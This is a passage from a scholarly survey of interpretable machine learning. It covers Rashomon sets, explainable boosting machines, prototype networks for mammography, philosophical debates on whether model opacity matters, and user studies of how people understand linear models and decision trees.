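where L is the loss on the training data and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. If the best model gets 33 per cent of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class with an error of at most 34 per cent. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in the class that belong to this set.

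Now take a complex class and a simpler class inside it, such as all linear models and those with a few whole-number weights. Suppose at least one simple model is within γ of the best complex model, measured by average loss over the whole population. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n training cases, the best simple model then has a training loss of at most

(lowest possible loss in the complex class) + γ + √( ln(1/ε) / 2n )

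with a probability of at least 1 − ε. With 6,217 training cases, as in Broward County, γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the last term is about 0.016. The best simple model would then have a training error at most 2.6 percentage points above the lowest error that any complex model could achieve in the population. A matching bound limits how far the training error can flatter the simple model, and this bound depends on the number of simple models, not on the much larger number of complex ones.

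All of this assumes that a good simple model exists. Semenova and colleagues use the size of the Rashomon set to estimate how likely this is. They suppose that the simple class is a random draw of models from the complex one. If the complex class has 100,000 models and 1 per cent of them are good, a draw of 526 has a more than 99 per cent chance of containing at least one good model. If 5 per cent are good, a draw of 104 is enough, and if 0.1 per cent are good, it takes 5,156.

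Semenova and colleagues acknowledge, however, that nobody chooses simple models at random. Small decision trees, for example, resemble one another, so they may all be bad at the same task. Semenova and colleagues therefore assume instead that models with similar outputs have similar losses, and that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. If both assumptions hold, a larger Rashomon set can contain more simple models that are also accurate.

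The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption. If the best network has a small tree close to it, then that tree is accurate, however many other good models there are. The assumption is therefore close to the claim that a sceptic doubts. Semenova and colleagues support it with known results about how well one kind of function can approximate another, but these results also show why it may fail for models that people can read. One result covers step functions, which include decision trees. With N steps and d inputs, the guaranteed error for sufficiently smooth functions shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving that error takes twice as many steps with one input, four times as many with two, and about a million times as many with 20. A tree with a million leaves still belongs to the mathematically simpler class, but it is too large for a person to read.

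Most of these conditions are also hard to check. The set of models that are good for the whole population is impossible to compute, and even the set for the training data is usually hard to measure. Semenova and colleagues suggest an easier check, which is to run several standard algorithms. If they perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a simple model is worth searching for. This is sensible advice about where to search, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed.

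*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that modellers who suspect noise in their data should expect simpler models to perform well, even if they don't know how much noise there is. In tests of trees and linear models on 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the model class became more complex. The argument seems to fit recidivism well, because whether someone faces a new charge depends on many things that court records don't contain. It fits much less well when the task is to label a clear photograph of a dog, because there is hardly any doubt about the right label.

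Breiman took the Rashomon effect as a reason to distrust what a readable model seemed to reveal about nature, while Rudin sees it as an advantage, because experts can pick the accurate model that makes most sense to them. They can both be right, because a court that only needs a prediction can choose freely among equally accurate rule lists, but a criminologist can't conclude from the chosen list that age or prior offences cause crime. Angelino and colleagues say that their rule lists are not causal models.

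### Additive models against boosted trees

The interpretable model usually compared with black boxes on structured data is now the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). It is closely related to the additive model with pairs that Caruana and colleagues applied to pneumonia. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) compare the EBM with logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. The tasks are to predict whether an American earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, whether a patient has heart disease, and whether a card payment is fraudulent. The figures are AUC scores, as in the pneumonia study.

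| Task | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM | EBM, run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 | 0.887 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.983 |

The EBM performs as well as XGBoost on income and fraud, and better on heart disease. But logistic regression is almost as good as the EBM on fraud and scores higher on heart disease in the second run. The heart disease scores also vary a good deal from test to test, with a standard deviation of 0.030 for logistic regression, so the ranking on that task means little. The EBM's curves and pairwise terms clearly help only on income.

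This is modest evidence. It covers three familiar datasets, and the first four columns appear to come from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that includes the EBM. Liyanage and Thayasivam report new runs only in the last column. They did not test neural networks trained in advance on many other tables, a newer alternative to boosted trees, so their results do not show whether additive models perform as well as those networks.

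One of their experiments illustrates the freedom that Rudin values. In the ordinary income model, sex was the fourth most important input. Liyanage and Thayasivam then searched for settings that also reduced the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn more than 50,000 dollars. Sex fell to tenth place and its importance score dropped from 0.44 to 0.14, while the AUC hardly changed, at 0.928. The two models are about equally accurate but rely on sex to very different degrees. The lower score does not prove that women get fairer predictions, because other inputs may carry the same information.

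### Simple models and partly readable networks

In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Grote distinguishes a strong and a moderate form of interpretability by design. The strong form uses only simple models, such as regressions and decision trees, while the moderate form combines a deep network with parts that people can interpret. Grote doubts that the strong form is feasible where deep networks do exceptionally well, as they do on many medical images, but he considers the moderate form promising.

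BagNet, an image classifier from 2019, is an example of the moderate form. It cuts a photograph into small patches, uses a network to find evidence for each class in every patch, and adds up the evidence. Its accuracy came close to that of the best networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Because the final step is a sum, a heat map of each patch's contribution is an exact account of that step, unlike an ordinary saliency map. But people still can't interpret the network that computes the evidence from each patch.

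Rudin prefers networks that classify by comparison with examples. Birdwatchers justify an identification by pointing at the head or the throat and saying what it resembles, and she wants a network whose calculation has the same form. During training, such a network selects parts of training images as prototypes for each class, such as the typical head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It scores a new photograph by

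score for a class = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where each s measures how closely some part of the photograph matches a prototype and each w is a learned weight. Suppose all weights are 1 and the photograph matches the sparrow's head, throat and feathers with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The score is 2.4, and if no other species scores higher, the network answers "clay-coloured sparrow". Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes from which her colleagues had built them.

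Grote's main case applies this approach to breast cancer. In 2021 Alina Barnett, Rudin and others built a network that estimates whether a lesion in a mammogram is malignant, which helps a doctor decide whether to order a biopsy. Radiologists pay close attention to the edge of a lesion, so the team had experts mark the edges on some training images, pixel by pixel. Training penalised the network for using other parts of the image. For a new mammogram, the network highlights the regions it used and shows the prototypes they resemble.

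According to Grote, the radiologists had an AUC of 0.91 and the network's was about 0.07 lower. Given one malignant and one benign lesion, the network therefore ranks them wrongly about 16 times in 100, compared with nine for the radiologists, though Grote describes its performance as close to theirs. He also considers it unclear how the network compares with an unrestricted one, which is the comparison needed to show whether interpretability reduced accuracy here.

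Grote has three replies to people who expect black-box networks to outperform simple models. First, as Rudin argues, better data and a better choice of variables can narrow the gap. Second, researchers can use a complex model to discover patterns and then use a simpler one in practice. Third, the best networks may be less superior than they appear, because researchers tune them to a benchmark and their advantage shrinks on other data. Chest X-ray models for Covid-19, for example, achieved high accuracy partly by using text printed on the images and the position of patients' shoulders. Grote concedes that these replies are empirical, so a new network could refute them. Even then, he would prefer a model with known and stable behaviour to one that usually performs very well but can fail badly.

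### Objections to prototypes

Prototypes show which image regions the network treats as similar, but not why. A radiologist who sees a jagged edge next to a jagged prototype will assume that the network matched the shape, but it may have matched the brightness or the grain of the film. The network computes the similarities using its earlier layers, which are as hard to interpret as those of any other network. The expert markings make it more likely that the network uses the right region, but they don't ensure that it uses the right property of that region.

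Grote raises more practical doubts. Nobody had yet shown that prototypes help developers control a model, or that doctors make fewer mistakes with them than with ordinary post hoc explanations. Training may become expensive if one network has to cover many diseases. The method also needs experts who know which features matter. Radiologists know this for the edges of lesions, but medical knowledge may not be advanced enough for some tasks, such as predicting how a disease will progress.

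Grote also asks whether it matters if a heat map is built into the last layers of a network or added afterwards. If it doesn't, the distinction between interpretable models and post hoc explanations becomes less clear. He still takes networks of this mixed kind to suggest that interpretable and opaque models differ in kind, not just in degree. It seems more natural to conclude that they differ only in degree, because a designer can make more or less of a network readable.

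The two heat maps differ in at least one way. The prototype network calculates its score from the similarities, so changing one changes the score. A map added afterwards can be completely wrong without affecting any prediction, as the experiments with random weights showed. But the similarities explain only the final sum. A doctor who asks why the network gave an edge a similarity of 0.9 needs an explanation of the earlier layers, and only post hoc explanations are available for those.

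## Whether opacity matters if a model works, from 2019

Rudin and the defenders of post hoc explanation both assume that opacity calls for a response, though they disagree about which one. From 2019 several philosophers questioned that assumption. Krishnan argued that people can pursue the benefits of interpretability directly, without interpretable models, and others argued that a well-tested model does not need to be transparent. Sullivan argued that opacity is not the main obstacle to scientists learning about the world with a model. If they are right, the contrast between simple models and networks matters less than it seems.

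### Pursuing the aims directly

Researchers do not agree on what "interpretability" means. Beisbart and Räz compare two definitions from computer science. Gilpin and colleagues require that humans can understand a system's operations, while Murdoch and colleagues require that people can extract relevant knowledge from a model about relationships in the data or those the model has learned. Breiman's random forest for hepatitis patients seems to meet only Murdoch's definition, because it showed that variable 12 was a good predictor, but nobody could follow the forest's votes. Gilpin's definition is also not much help without an account of what understanding is.

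Krishnan goes some way towards abandoning the notion of interpretability. According to Beisbart and Räz, she accepts that interpretability can help people justify a model, deal with bias and discrimination, and combine human judgement with machine learning. But she argues that people can describe each of these aims without mentioning interpretability, and should therefore pursue them directly.

This is most plausible for justification. A hospital can check whether to believe the melanoma network by comparing its predictions with biopsy results from new patients. It would need this test even if its doctors could read the network. Anyone can read the three-rule list for defendants in Broward County, for example, but only the court records show that such lists misclassify about one person in three.

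Discrimination is similar. Comparing COMPAS's scores with court records revealed the racial difference in its errors even though its formula is secret, so discovering the difference did not require a readable model. The readable rule lists had the same problem, so readability did not remove it either.

Combining a model with human judgement is harder, because doctors who don't know what a model bases its prediction on may not know when to overrule it. Grote cites studies in which faulty algorithmic diagnoses misled doctors. A readable model may not solve this problem. Grote also cites research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which suggests that people struggle to notice errors even in quite simple interpretable models because they have too much information to deal with. This supports Krishnan's approach, because finding out whether a model helps doctors decide requires measuring their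 decisions with and without it.

Her approach works less well when someone has to account for a decision. Beisbart and Räz think people affected by a decision mainly want the reasons that justify it, and may not need a full account of how the model works. But giving those reasons still requires some explanation of the decision. The customer of the Austrian phone company can't learn from accuracy tests what in her data counted against her.

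Beisbart and Räz reply to Krishnan that interpretability may be valuable in itself and may also, like money, be a useful means to many ends. People could describe everything they buy without mentioning money, but they would still be worse off without it. Räz also addresses the complaint about meaning by studying what makes simple models understandable.

The comparison with money is good because money is especially useful to people who do not yet know what they will need. Someone who audits a model for errors has to decide which groups of patients to compare. In the pneumonia data, for example, no one noticed the misleading effect of chest pain until Caruana and colleagues could read their model's graphs.

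Krishnan's argument therefore implies that simplicity alone is no reason to prefer a model. If a hospital can state its aims and test for them, it should choose whichever model meets them better. But it has a reason to prefer the model its doctors can read if it is worried about problems it can't yet identify.

### Testing models like drugs

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they are still not sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, because their theory of the disease implied this would make recurrence less likely. Clinical trials later showed the theory was false.

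The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that hospitals should judge machine learning models by the standard they apply to other treatments. As Grote summarises his view, medical knowledge is so incomplete that causal explanations of a model's output would often be misleading, so hospitals should test models, preferably in randomised controlled trials. Such a trial might randomly assign patients to doctors who use the model or to doctors who don't, and compare how the patients fare. This is a stricter test than measuring accuracy, because a more accurate diagnosis doesn't always make patients healthier.

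Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar position called computational reliabilism, which draws on philosophical work about computer simulations. According to Grote, they think four things can justify a doctor's belief in a model's output:

- developers have verified and validated the model,
- its results are robust,
- there is a record of successful and unsuccessful uses, and
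- experts have contributed their knowledge.

*Response to our reviewers* lists the worries that the commentators shared, one of which was that reliability may be necessary for trust but not sufficient. It accepts that transparency could be a further safeguard, though it may not be enough by itself.

Grote finds these conditions promising but too vague to apply. He also criticises their definition of reliability, on which a reliable model is more likely to be correct than an unreliable one. By that definition, a new model that is right 57 per cent of the time might count as reliable if the old one is right 55 per cent of the time.

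Grote mainly objects to London's comparison with drugs. If a drug trial includes enough people from all the relevant groups, doctors often assume that the drug will work about as well in ordinary hospitals, although philosophers dispute how far this is justified. A model that works in one hospital may fail in another in the same city because the second hospital uses different cameras, treats different kinds of patients or labels its data differently. During development, for example, one model detected diabetic eye disease better than expert ophthalmologists did, but in a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

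The chest X-ray study that Grote mentions as a case of inflated accuracy is also good evidence for this objection. Nick Oh and Helen Jin describe it in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied networks that had done well at detecting Covid-19 in X-rays held back from training. Saliency maps highlighted the edges of the images, the outline of the heart and the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. To check whether the networks used the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. This changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

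The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, which marked their images differently. The networks lost about half their performance when the researchers tested them on X-rays from new hospitals.

London could reply that more testing exposed the problem, so the remedy is to test models in more hospitals. This would catch reliance on the markers, but it might miss reliance on how radiographers positioned patients, which also predicted the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. A network that relied on positioning could pass the test at the new hospital and still fail if a hospital began to position all its patients alike.

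Oh and Jin point out that a single X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show which feature the network uses. Without such an X-ray, researchers have to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. They would do this only if they suspected that positioning mattered, and they are more likely to suspect it if they know something about what the network responds to.

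A trial can also miss a serious error that affects few people. Suppose a pneumonia model sends 1,000 patients home, 30 of whom have asthma. If 1 per cent of the others die but 10 per cent of those with asthma do, there will be about 13 deaths, compared with 10 if asthma made no difference. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Drug trials have the same weakness, since they measure average effects. The researchers on the pneumonia project, however, noticed the asthma error by reading a rule, before the model had harmed anyone.

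Grote grants that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work on new data. Developers could instead train a network on so much varied data that few new cases would differ much from it, but medical datasets are often small, partly because of privacy rules. He also notes that changes in the data can make any statistical model less reliable, though deep networks are especially vulnerable because they use so many inputs.

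London's argument implies that a hospital should use the network if patients do better with it, and that choosing a simpler model instead could lead to avoidable deaths. Grote's objection makes the simple model more attractive when the evidence comes from only a few places. For instance, someone inspecting the additive pneumonia model could see from its flat heart-rate graph that it had learned nothing about normal heart rates, and would know not to rely on that graph in a hospital that recorded them.

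### Models that explain little and models that explain more

Hospitals mostly want good predictions, but scientists also use models to find out why things happen. Sullivan rejects the intuitive view that they would learn more from a model they understand. One of her examples is Schelling's simple checkerboard model, in which mild preferences about neighbours lead to segregation.

When Schelling introduced the model, there was no evidence that such preferences cause segregation in real cities. The model gave what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, because it showed that segregation could arise from individual preferences without institutional racism. It did not give a how-actually explanation of why any real city was segregated. Many years later, W. A. V. Clark found limited evidence that preferences are one of the actual causes. His research did not make the model easier to understand,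 but the model could help explain real segregation only after his research had reduced the link uncertainty, which is the lack of evidence connecting the model to the world.

Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or healthy. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand and explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Its developers trained it mainly on white skin, and it is unreliable on other skin tones. Sullivan thinks this limits the population the network can help doctors understand, but that they still gain some understanding from it.

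The second network, called Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical problems from health records. It did surprisingly well on schizophrenia but had trouble with diabetes without complications, which should have been easy to predict. Its developers suspected that diabetes tests were too common in routine check-ups to distinguish patients who would develop the disease. Sullivan thinks this suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so it is unclear how much the network reveals about disease.

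The third network predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs. Wang and Kosinski published it in 2018, using pictures of white Americans from dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, the network identified which was which 91 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan adds that much of the other evidence counts against the theory.

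| Model | Can people follow it? | Evidence linking it to the world | What it helps explain, according to Sullivan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schelling's model when he introduced it | Easily | None | How segregation could arise |
| Schelling's model after Clark's research | Easily | Some | Partly why real cities are segregated |
| Melanoma network | No | Extensive | Why a mole needs a biopsy |
| Deep Patient | No | Partial | How records could predict disease |
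| Sexual-orientation network | No | Very weak | At most, how photographs could predict orientation |

The melanoma network explains more than Schelling's original model, although nobody can follow how it works. Sullivan concludes that scientists do not need a simple or transparent model to understand the world.

Sullivan thinks people must know something about a model to learn from it. If they knew only that Schelling's model turns a mixed board into a segregated one, it could not help them explain segregation. But they can ignore many details. A computer can calculate 7! by multiplying the numbers one by one and keeping a running total, or by first finding 6! and multiplying it by 7. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials does not have to know which method the computer uses. Sullivan thinks the opacity of networks is mostly of this harmless kind. Developers know how they trained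 and tested a network, and saliency maps can give them a rough idea of what it responds to.

### Whether the links can be checked without understanding the model

Räz and Beisbart replied directly to Sullivan. They accept that link uncertainty limits what people can learn from a model, but they don't accept that opacity is harmless. Sullivan compares three networks that differ in their links to the world and are equally opaque. Because opacity doesn't vary, the comparison can show that the links matter but not that opacity is harmless.

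They also reject the comparison with factorials. The climate scientist knows exactly which function the computer calculates, but not how. With a network, people do not know the function either. Even for black-and-white images of handwritten digits only 28 by 28 pixels in size, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. Nobody has a short rule that gives the right answer for all of them, or one that gives the network's answer. In Räz's terms, the network lacks functional interpretability.

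Räz and Beisbart think Sullivan's conclusion depends on what she means by understanding. If scientists only want a list of correlations or ideas for further research, an opaque network can help them. But if they want to know why something happens, they need something close to a how-actually explanation, and a network may predict well for the wrong reasons. Räz and Beisbart see the pneumonia project as an example of this danger. They also think Deep Patient does not even give a how-possibly explanation of disease, because it shows only that a computer can predict disease from records.

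It is also unclear why networks predict well at all. Räz and Beisbart cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which networks learned training images whose labels had been randomly shuffled. If networks can memorise their training data, it is puzzling that they don't do so with correctly labelled images and then fail on new ones. A mathematical limit on a network's error on new data would make it less likely that its success depended on accidental patterns, but researchers had such results mostly for simplified models. Räz and Beisbart accept, however, that scientists might understand why a particular network works without having a general theory.

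Their best point is that link uncertainty and opacity are not independent. Scientists can look for evidence that a feature matters in the world only if they know the model uses it. In Sullivan's own example, one of her reasons for doubting the link between the orientation network and hormones was that the network used grooming. If nobody had known that, the high accuracy might have looked like much better evidence for the theory.

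Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that the nature of link uncertainty is unclear and that Sullivan overstates how much machine-learning models explain. In her view, these models are based on evidence, since they find real dependencies in data, but scientists don't know the causal mechanisms behind those dependencies. She therefore compares them to phenomenological models, which describe a pattern without explaining what produces it. For example, a formula might predict tides from past records and not mention the moon. On this view, the hospital data already support the link between asthma and survival, and the missing mechanism is intensive care.

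Oh and Jin go further and argue that scientists would not understand the world even if they had a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation of that model. Reliability means the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness means the explanation matches the model. Neither requires the model to work the same way as the thing it predicts.

Suppose two models perfectly predict which neighbourhoods will become segregated, one from residents' preferences and the other from lenders' decisions. A faithful explanation of each would correctly describe how that model works, but at most one model would match how segregation arises in the city. Someone with only one model and its explanation could not tell whether that model did. She would need other evidence, such as a study of how people choose their homes or an experiment that changed the lenders' rules.

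Oh and Jin consider the reply that a modeller could build the right causal structure into the model. They answer that the explanation would then only repeat the modeller's assumption. It might be correct, but it would be supported by the evidence for that assumption, not by the model's success.

They wrote about opaque models, but their argument applies equally to simple ones. The graphs of an additive model show exactly what it computes, yet the asthma graph was still a poor guide to the danger of asthma. Replacing a network with a readable model solves the problem of faithfulness but doesn't settle how the world works. So Sullivan is right that simplicity does not make a model explanatory. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan also accepts that networks need not resemble what they model, but argues that they can still be useful to science in the way that highly idealised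 toy models are.

A scientist choosing between the two kinds of model should therefore consider what she will do next. With a readable model, she can immediately see which relationship to investigate, such as the one between asthma and survival. With a network, she first has to find out what it has learned, and her explanation may be incomplete or wrong. This extra work may be worthwhile if the network predicts much better, because it may be using a pattern that the simple model cannot represent. In either case, she needs separate evidence before she can claim to have found a cause.

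In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that when mistakes would do more harm, scientists need both stronger evidence from outside the model and more transparency within it. A network might therefore be transparent enough to suggest which moles researchers should study, but too opaque to justify a theory that doctors will use to decide who gets treated.

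## The philosophical study of simple models, 2016 to 2024

Both sides of the debate over whether opacity matters have mostly assumed that linear models and small decision trees are transparent. Lipton questioned this assumption in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He noted that computer scientists often called a model interpretable without defining the term, and that those who did define it meant different things. He therefore distinguished three notions of transparency and asked which models satisfy each.

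### Lipton's three notions

A model is simulatable if a person can take in all of it at once. Lipton suggests that the person should be able to work through every calculation in a reasonable time, given an input and the parameters. A model is decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. Linear models have it because people understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data they have not seen. Lipton adds that human beings have none of these three kinds of transparency.

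Simulatability depends on size, which can mean the size of the whole model or the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path has 2²⁰ leaves, about a million. A person could work out one prediction in 20 easy steps but could not read the whole tree. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A deep tree or a linear model with very many inputs could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

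For example, a spam filter with weights for 10,000 words is much harder to simulate than a network with two inputs and three hidden units (units between the input and the output), which has only 13 parameters. But each weight in the filter has a plain meaning, which is how much a word counts towards spam. A hidden unit may respond to a mixture of both inputs that has no name. The network is therefore more simulatable and the filter more decomposable.

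Linear models can lose decomposability too. They often need inputs heavily engineered by experts to predict as well as a network, as Lipton found in his own work on clinical records. Their weights can also change depending on which other inputs are included. If people at high risk of flu are more likely to get vaccinated, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive weight when its inputs leave out old age, infancy and weak immunity, and a negative weight when they are included.

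Lipton thinks that choosing between a linear model and a deep network often means trading algorithmic transparency against decomposability, because networks can work with raw inputs that people understand. This overstates how decomposable networks are, since his definition also requires intuitive explanations of the parameters and calculations, which deep networks rarely have.

Researchers still use Lipton's notions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, treats trees of limited depth as simulatable and linear and additive models as decomposable. It calls the nearest-neighbour method transparent because the method's predictions depend only on the most similar stored cases. This stretches Lipton's third notion, which was about training, because the nearest-neighbour method involves hardly any training.

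### Guessing what a model will predict

Researchers can test whether people can simulate a model. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) asked people recruited online to work out the outputs of decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks, and to say what would happen if an input changed slightly. Participants did better with the trees and regressions than with the networks, at least for the models and datasets tested. The paper also proposed an upper limit on interpretability, the number of arithmetic operations at which users can no longer do these tasks.

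In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues also asked what people do with the understanding they gain. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated flat prices on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression.

All participants saw the same eight facts about each flat. Those who had a model also saw the same prediction, and only the presentation of the model varied. Some had a model that used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used all eight. Within each group, half saw the coefficients and half saw only the prediction. The researchers kept the predictions identical by giving both models the same coefficients for the two shared inputs and picking flats for which the rounded results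 agreed. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, a fifth group had no model.

After practising on ten flats, the participants with a model saw twelve new ones. For each flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

As expected, people who saw the two coefficients, 350,000 dollars per bathroom and 1,000 dollars per square foot, guessed the model's predictions best. But those who saw all eight coefficients guessed worst, behind even people who saw none. The researchers had not planned that comparison, though their second experiment gave the same result. It supports Lipton's point that a linear form is not enough. The limit may be much lower than his talk of high-dimensional models suggests, since eight coefficients were already too many for these participants.

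People understood the two-input model better than the eight-input black box, but they did not use it better. In the first experiment they reported more confidence in it but followed its predictions no more closely than the black box's. On ordinary flats both models were more accurate than the participants, who would have done better to follow either one.

The last two flats exposed a fault in the model. One was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added 700,000 dollars for the two extra bathrooms, as it would have for a five-bedroom flat. People who could see the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. The later experiments were designed to find out why.

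| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Two-input model only, and half the people got a warning about unusual flats | People corrected it less without the warning, with no significant difference when they had it |

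Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. They had also considered that people who correctly guessed the model's overly high prediction might then stick to it in their own estimate. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing.

The experiments measured two kinds of understanding. Participants had to understand the model to predict its output, and to correct that output they also had to compare it with what they knew about flats. Seeing the small model's coefficients helped them with the first task but hindered them in the second. The coefficients helped the researchers with both. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could invent the flat with three bathrooms because they could see that the model would overvalue it. Visible coefficients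 may therefore be more useful for finding faults than for pricing flats. The participants were laypeople working with linear models of one housing market, so doctors who use a familiar score might behave differently.

### Weights and rules

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared linear weights with decision trees. They trained small networks to classify wines or mushrooms from six measurements, then approximated each network with a linear formula and a tree. The 340 participants predicted the network's answer in 40 trials, sometimes with the formula or tree in front of them and sometimes from memory. Some participants got a mixture of formula and tree. The researchers chose the trials so that someone who applied either the formula or the tree perfectly would match the network 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

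With the tree in view, people were right 74.8 per cent of the time about wine and 78.7 per cent about mushrooms, but from memory they scored 63.9 per cent on both. Those given the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. From memory, people given weights scored higher on wine than those given trees (72.3 against 63.9 per cent), but with the explanation in view, those given trees scored higher on mushrooms (78.7 against 65.6 per cent). Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that the mushroom data are less linear and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

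The general public would score even lower, because the researchers had used a short comprehension test to exclude another 300 people. The study is also about approximations to a network rather than models that people use directly. But the participants had to read a real formula or tree, so the results are relevant to how people understand formulas and trees.

### From the parts up and from the whole down

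Räz studied simple models through their mathematics in an article published in its final form in 2024. He asked what enables people to grasp the predictor function of a linear model, a decision tree, a MARS model and a generalized additive model, and whether it is the same for all four.

The graph of the linear formula price = 40 + 2 · area − 5 · distance is a tilted plane. A given change in an input has the same effect everywhere, which is true only of linear models. Someone who knows the price of one flat, and how it changes with one more square metre and one more kilometre, can work out the price of every other flat. Räz says people can grasp such a function from the bottom up, because its local shape is the same as its global shape.

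Anyone who knows some algebra can also grasp the formula through its notation, by seeing that it is a sum of weighted inputs. Räz thinks that philosophers of understanding have paid too little attention to this role of notation. Visualisation helps too, but nobody can graph a formula with ten inputs, and he finds it implausible that this alone makes the formula uninterpretable.

A tree works differently because, in Räz's terms, people grasp it from the top down, through the way it partitions the input space. For example, a tree might price flats of up to 60 square metres at 110, and larger ones at 190 within 5 kilometres of the centre and 150 further out. Someone who tries small changes to a flat of 40 square metres will see no change in price and learn nothing about large flats. To understand the tree, she has to start with all flats, see how the questions divide them into groups, and then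 look up the value for each group.

Each question in a tree splits one existing group of flats in two, so the sequence of answers that leads to a group also describes it. If the flats were divided into arbitrary rectangles of area and distance instead, the boundaries might be hard to describe. Because a tree's groups are described by their answers, a drawing of the tree can help with functions that have too many inputs to graph.

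Räz looked for a mathematical property that all highly interpretable functions share and did not find one. Such functions need not be linear, smooth, continuous or monotone, because small decision trees may be none of these. Linear models and trees have only constant functions in common. For example, a model that prices every flat at 150 can be written as a tree with no splits or as a linear model whose weights are all zero. Räz therefore distinguishes two paradigms of interpretability, one for linear models and one for trees.

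Interviews by Bin Rawshan and colleagues give this distinction some empirical support. They asked 24 students to think aloud while using weights and trees. With weights, some students roughly multiplied and added, while others noted which inputs were high and which way each one pushed the result. With trees, they started at the top and followed the branches. This difference may also explain why trees were harder to use from memory. A wrong threshold near the top of a tree can send the reader down the wrong branch, whereas forgetting one weight affects only one term in a sum. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72.

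MARS and additive models extend the linear paradigm in different ways. In an additive model, a reader can no longer infer the rest of the area curve from one stretch of it, but she can still study area without considering distance. MARS allows interactions between inputs and builds them from simple hinge functions. People study both kinds of model by dividing the formula into parts that each depend on one input or a small group of inputs, then plotting or examining each part.

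MARS comes closest to combining the two paradigms, because it adds up terms like a linear model and splits the range of its inputs like a tree. But Räz regards having few variables and having few splits as two kinds of simplicity, which modellers balance only on pragmatic grounds. He therefore thinks that MARS contains both paradigms without merging them.

### Four dimensions and no single score

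Räz draws four dimensions of interpretability from these cases. A function becomes harder to grasp as

- the number of inputs grows,
- the model itself gets larger,
- the effects of single inputs become less linear, and
- interactions involve more inputs or become more complicated.

Räz doubts that these can be combined into a single score. Rating models by how many inputs interact, for instance, would misjudge some trees. People cannot plot the joint effect of three inputs, but a tree that splits on area, then distance, then age has an interaction between three inputs and is still easy to read, because the interaction consists of a few yes-or-no questions. Choosing between MARS and an additive model means accepting either interactions or complicated curves, and there is no rule for how many bends in a curve are as bad as one interaction.

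Without a score, interpretability cannot be defined by a threshold. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) therefore calls it very hard, if not impossible, to give formal criteria for functional interpretability. People can grasp simple predictor functions, but simplicity takes different forms and has no formal characterisation.

The experiments only partly confirm Räz's dimensions. The New York participants found a model with eight coefficients much harder than one with two, as Räz would expect. But in the study of wine and mushrooms, increasing the tree's depth from two to three, or the number of weights from three to six, made no significant difference. Those increases are small, and the dimensions may matter more over a wider range. The New York result also shows that presentation matters apart from the function's values, because both models gave the same rounded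 predictions for the flats shown. This fits Räz's view that people grasp a function through the form of its representation.

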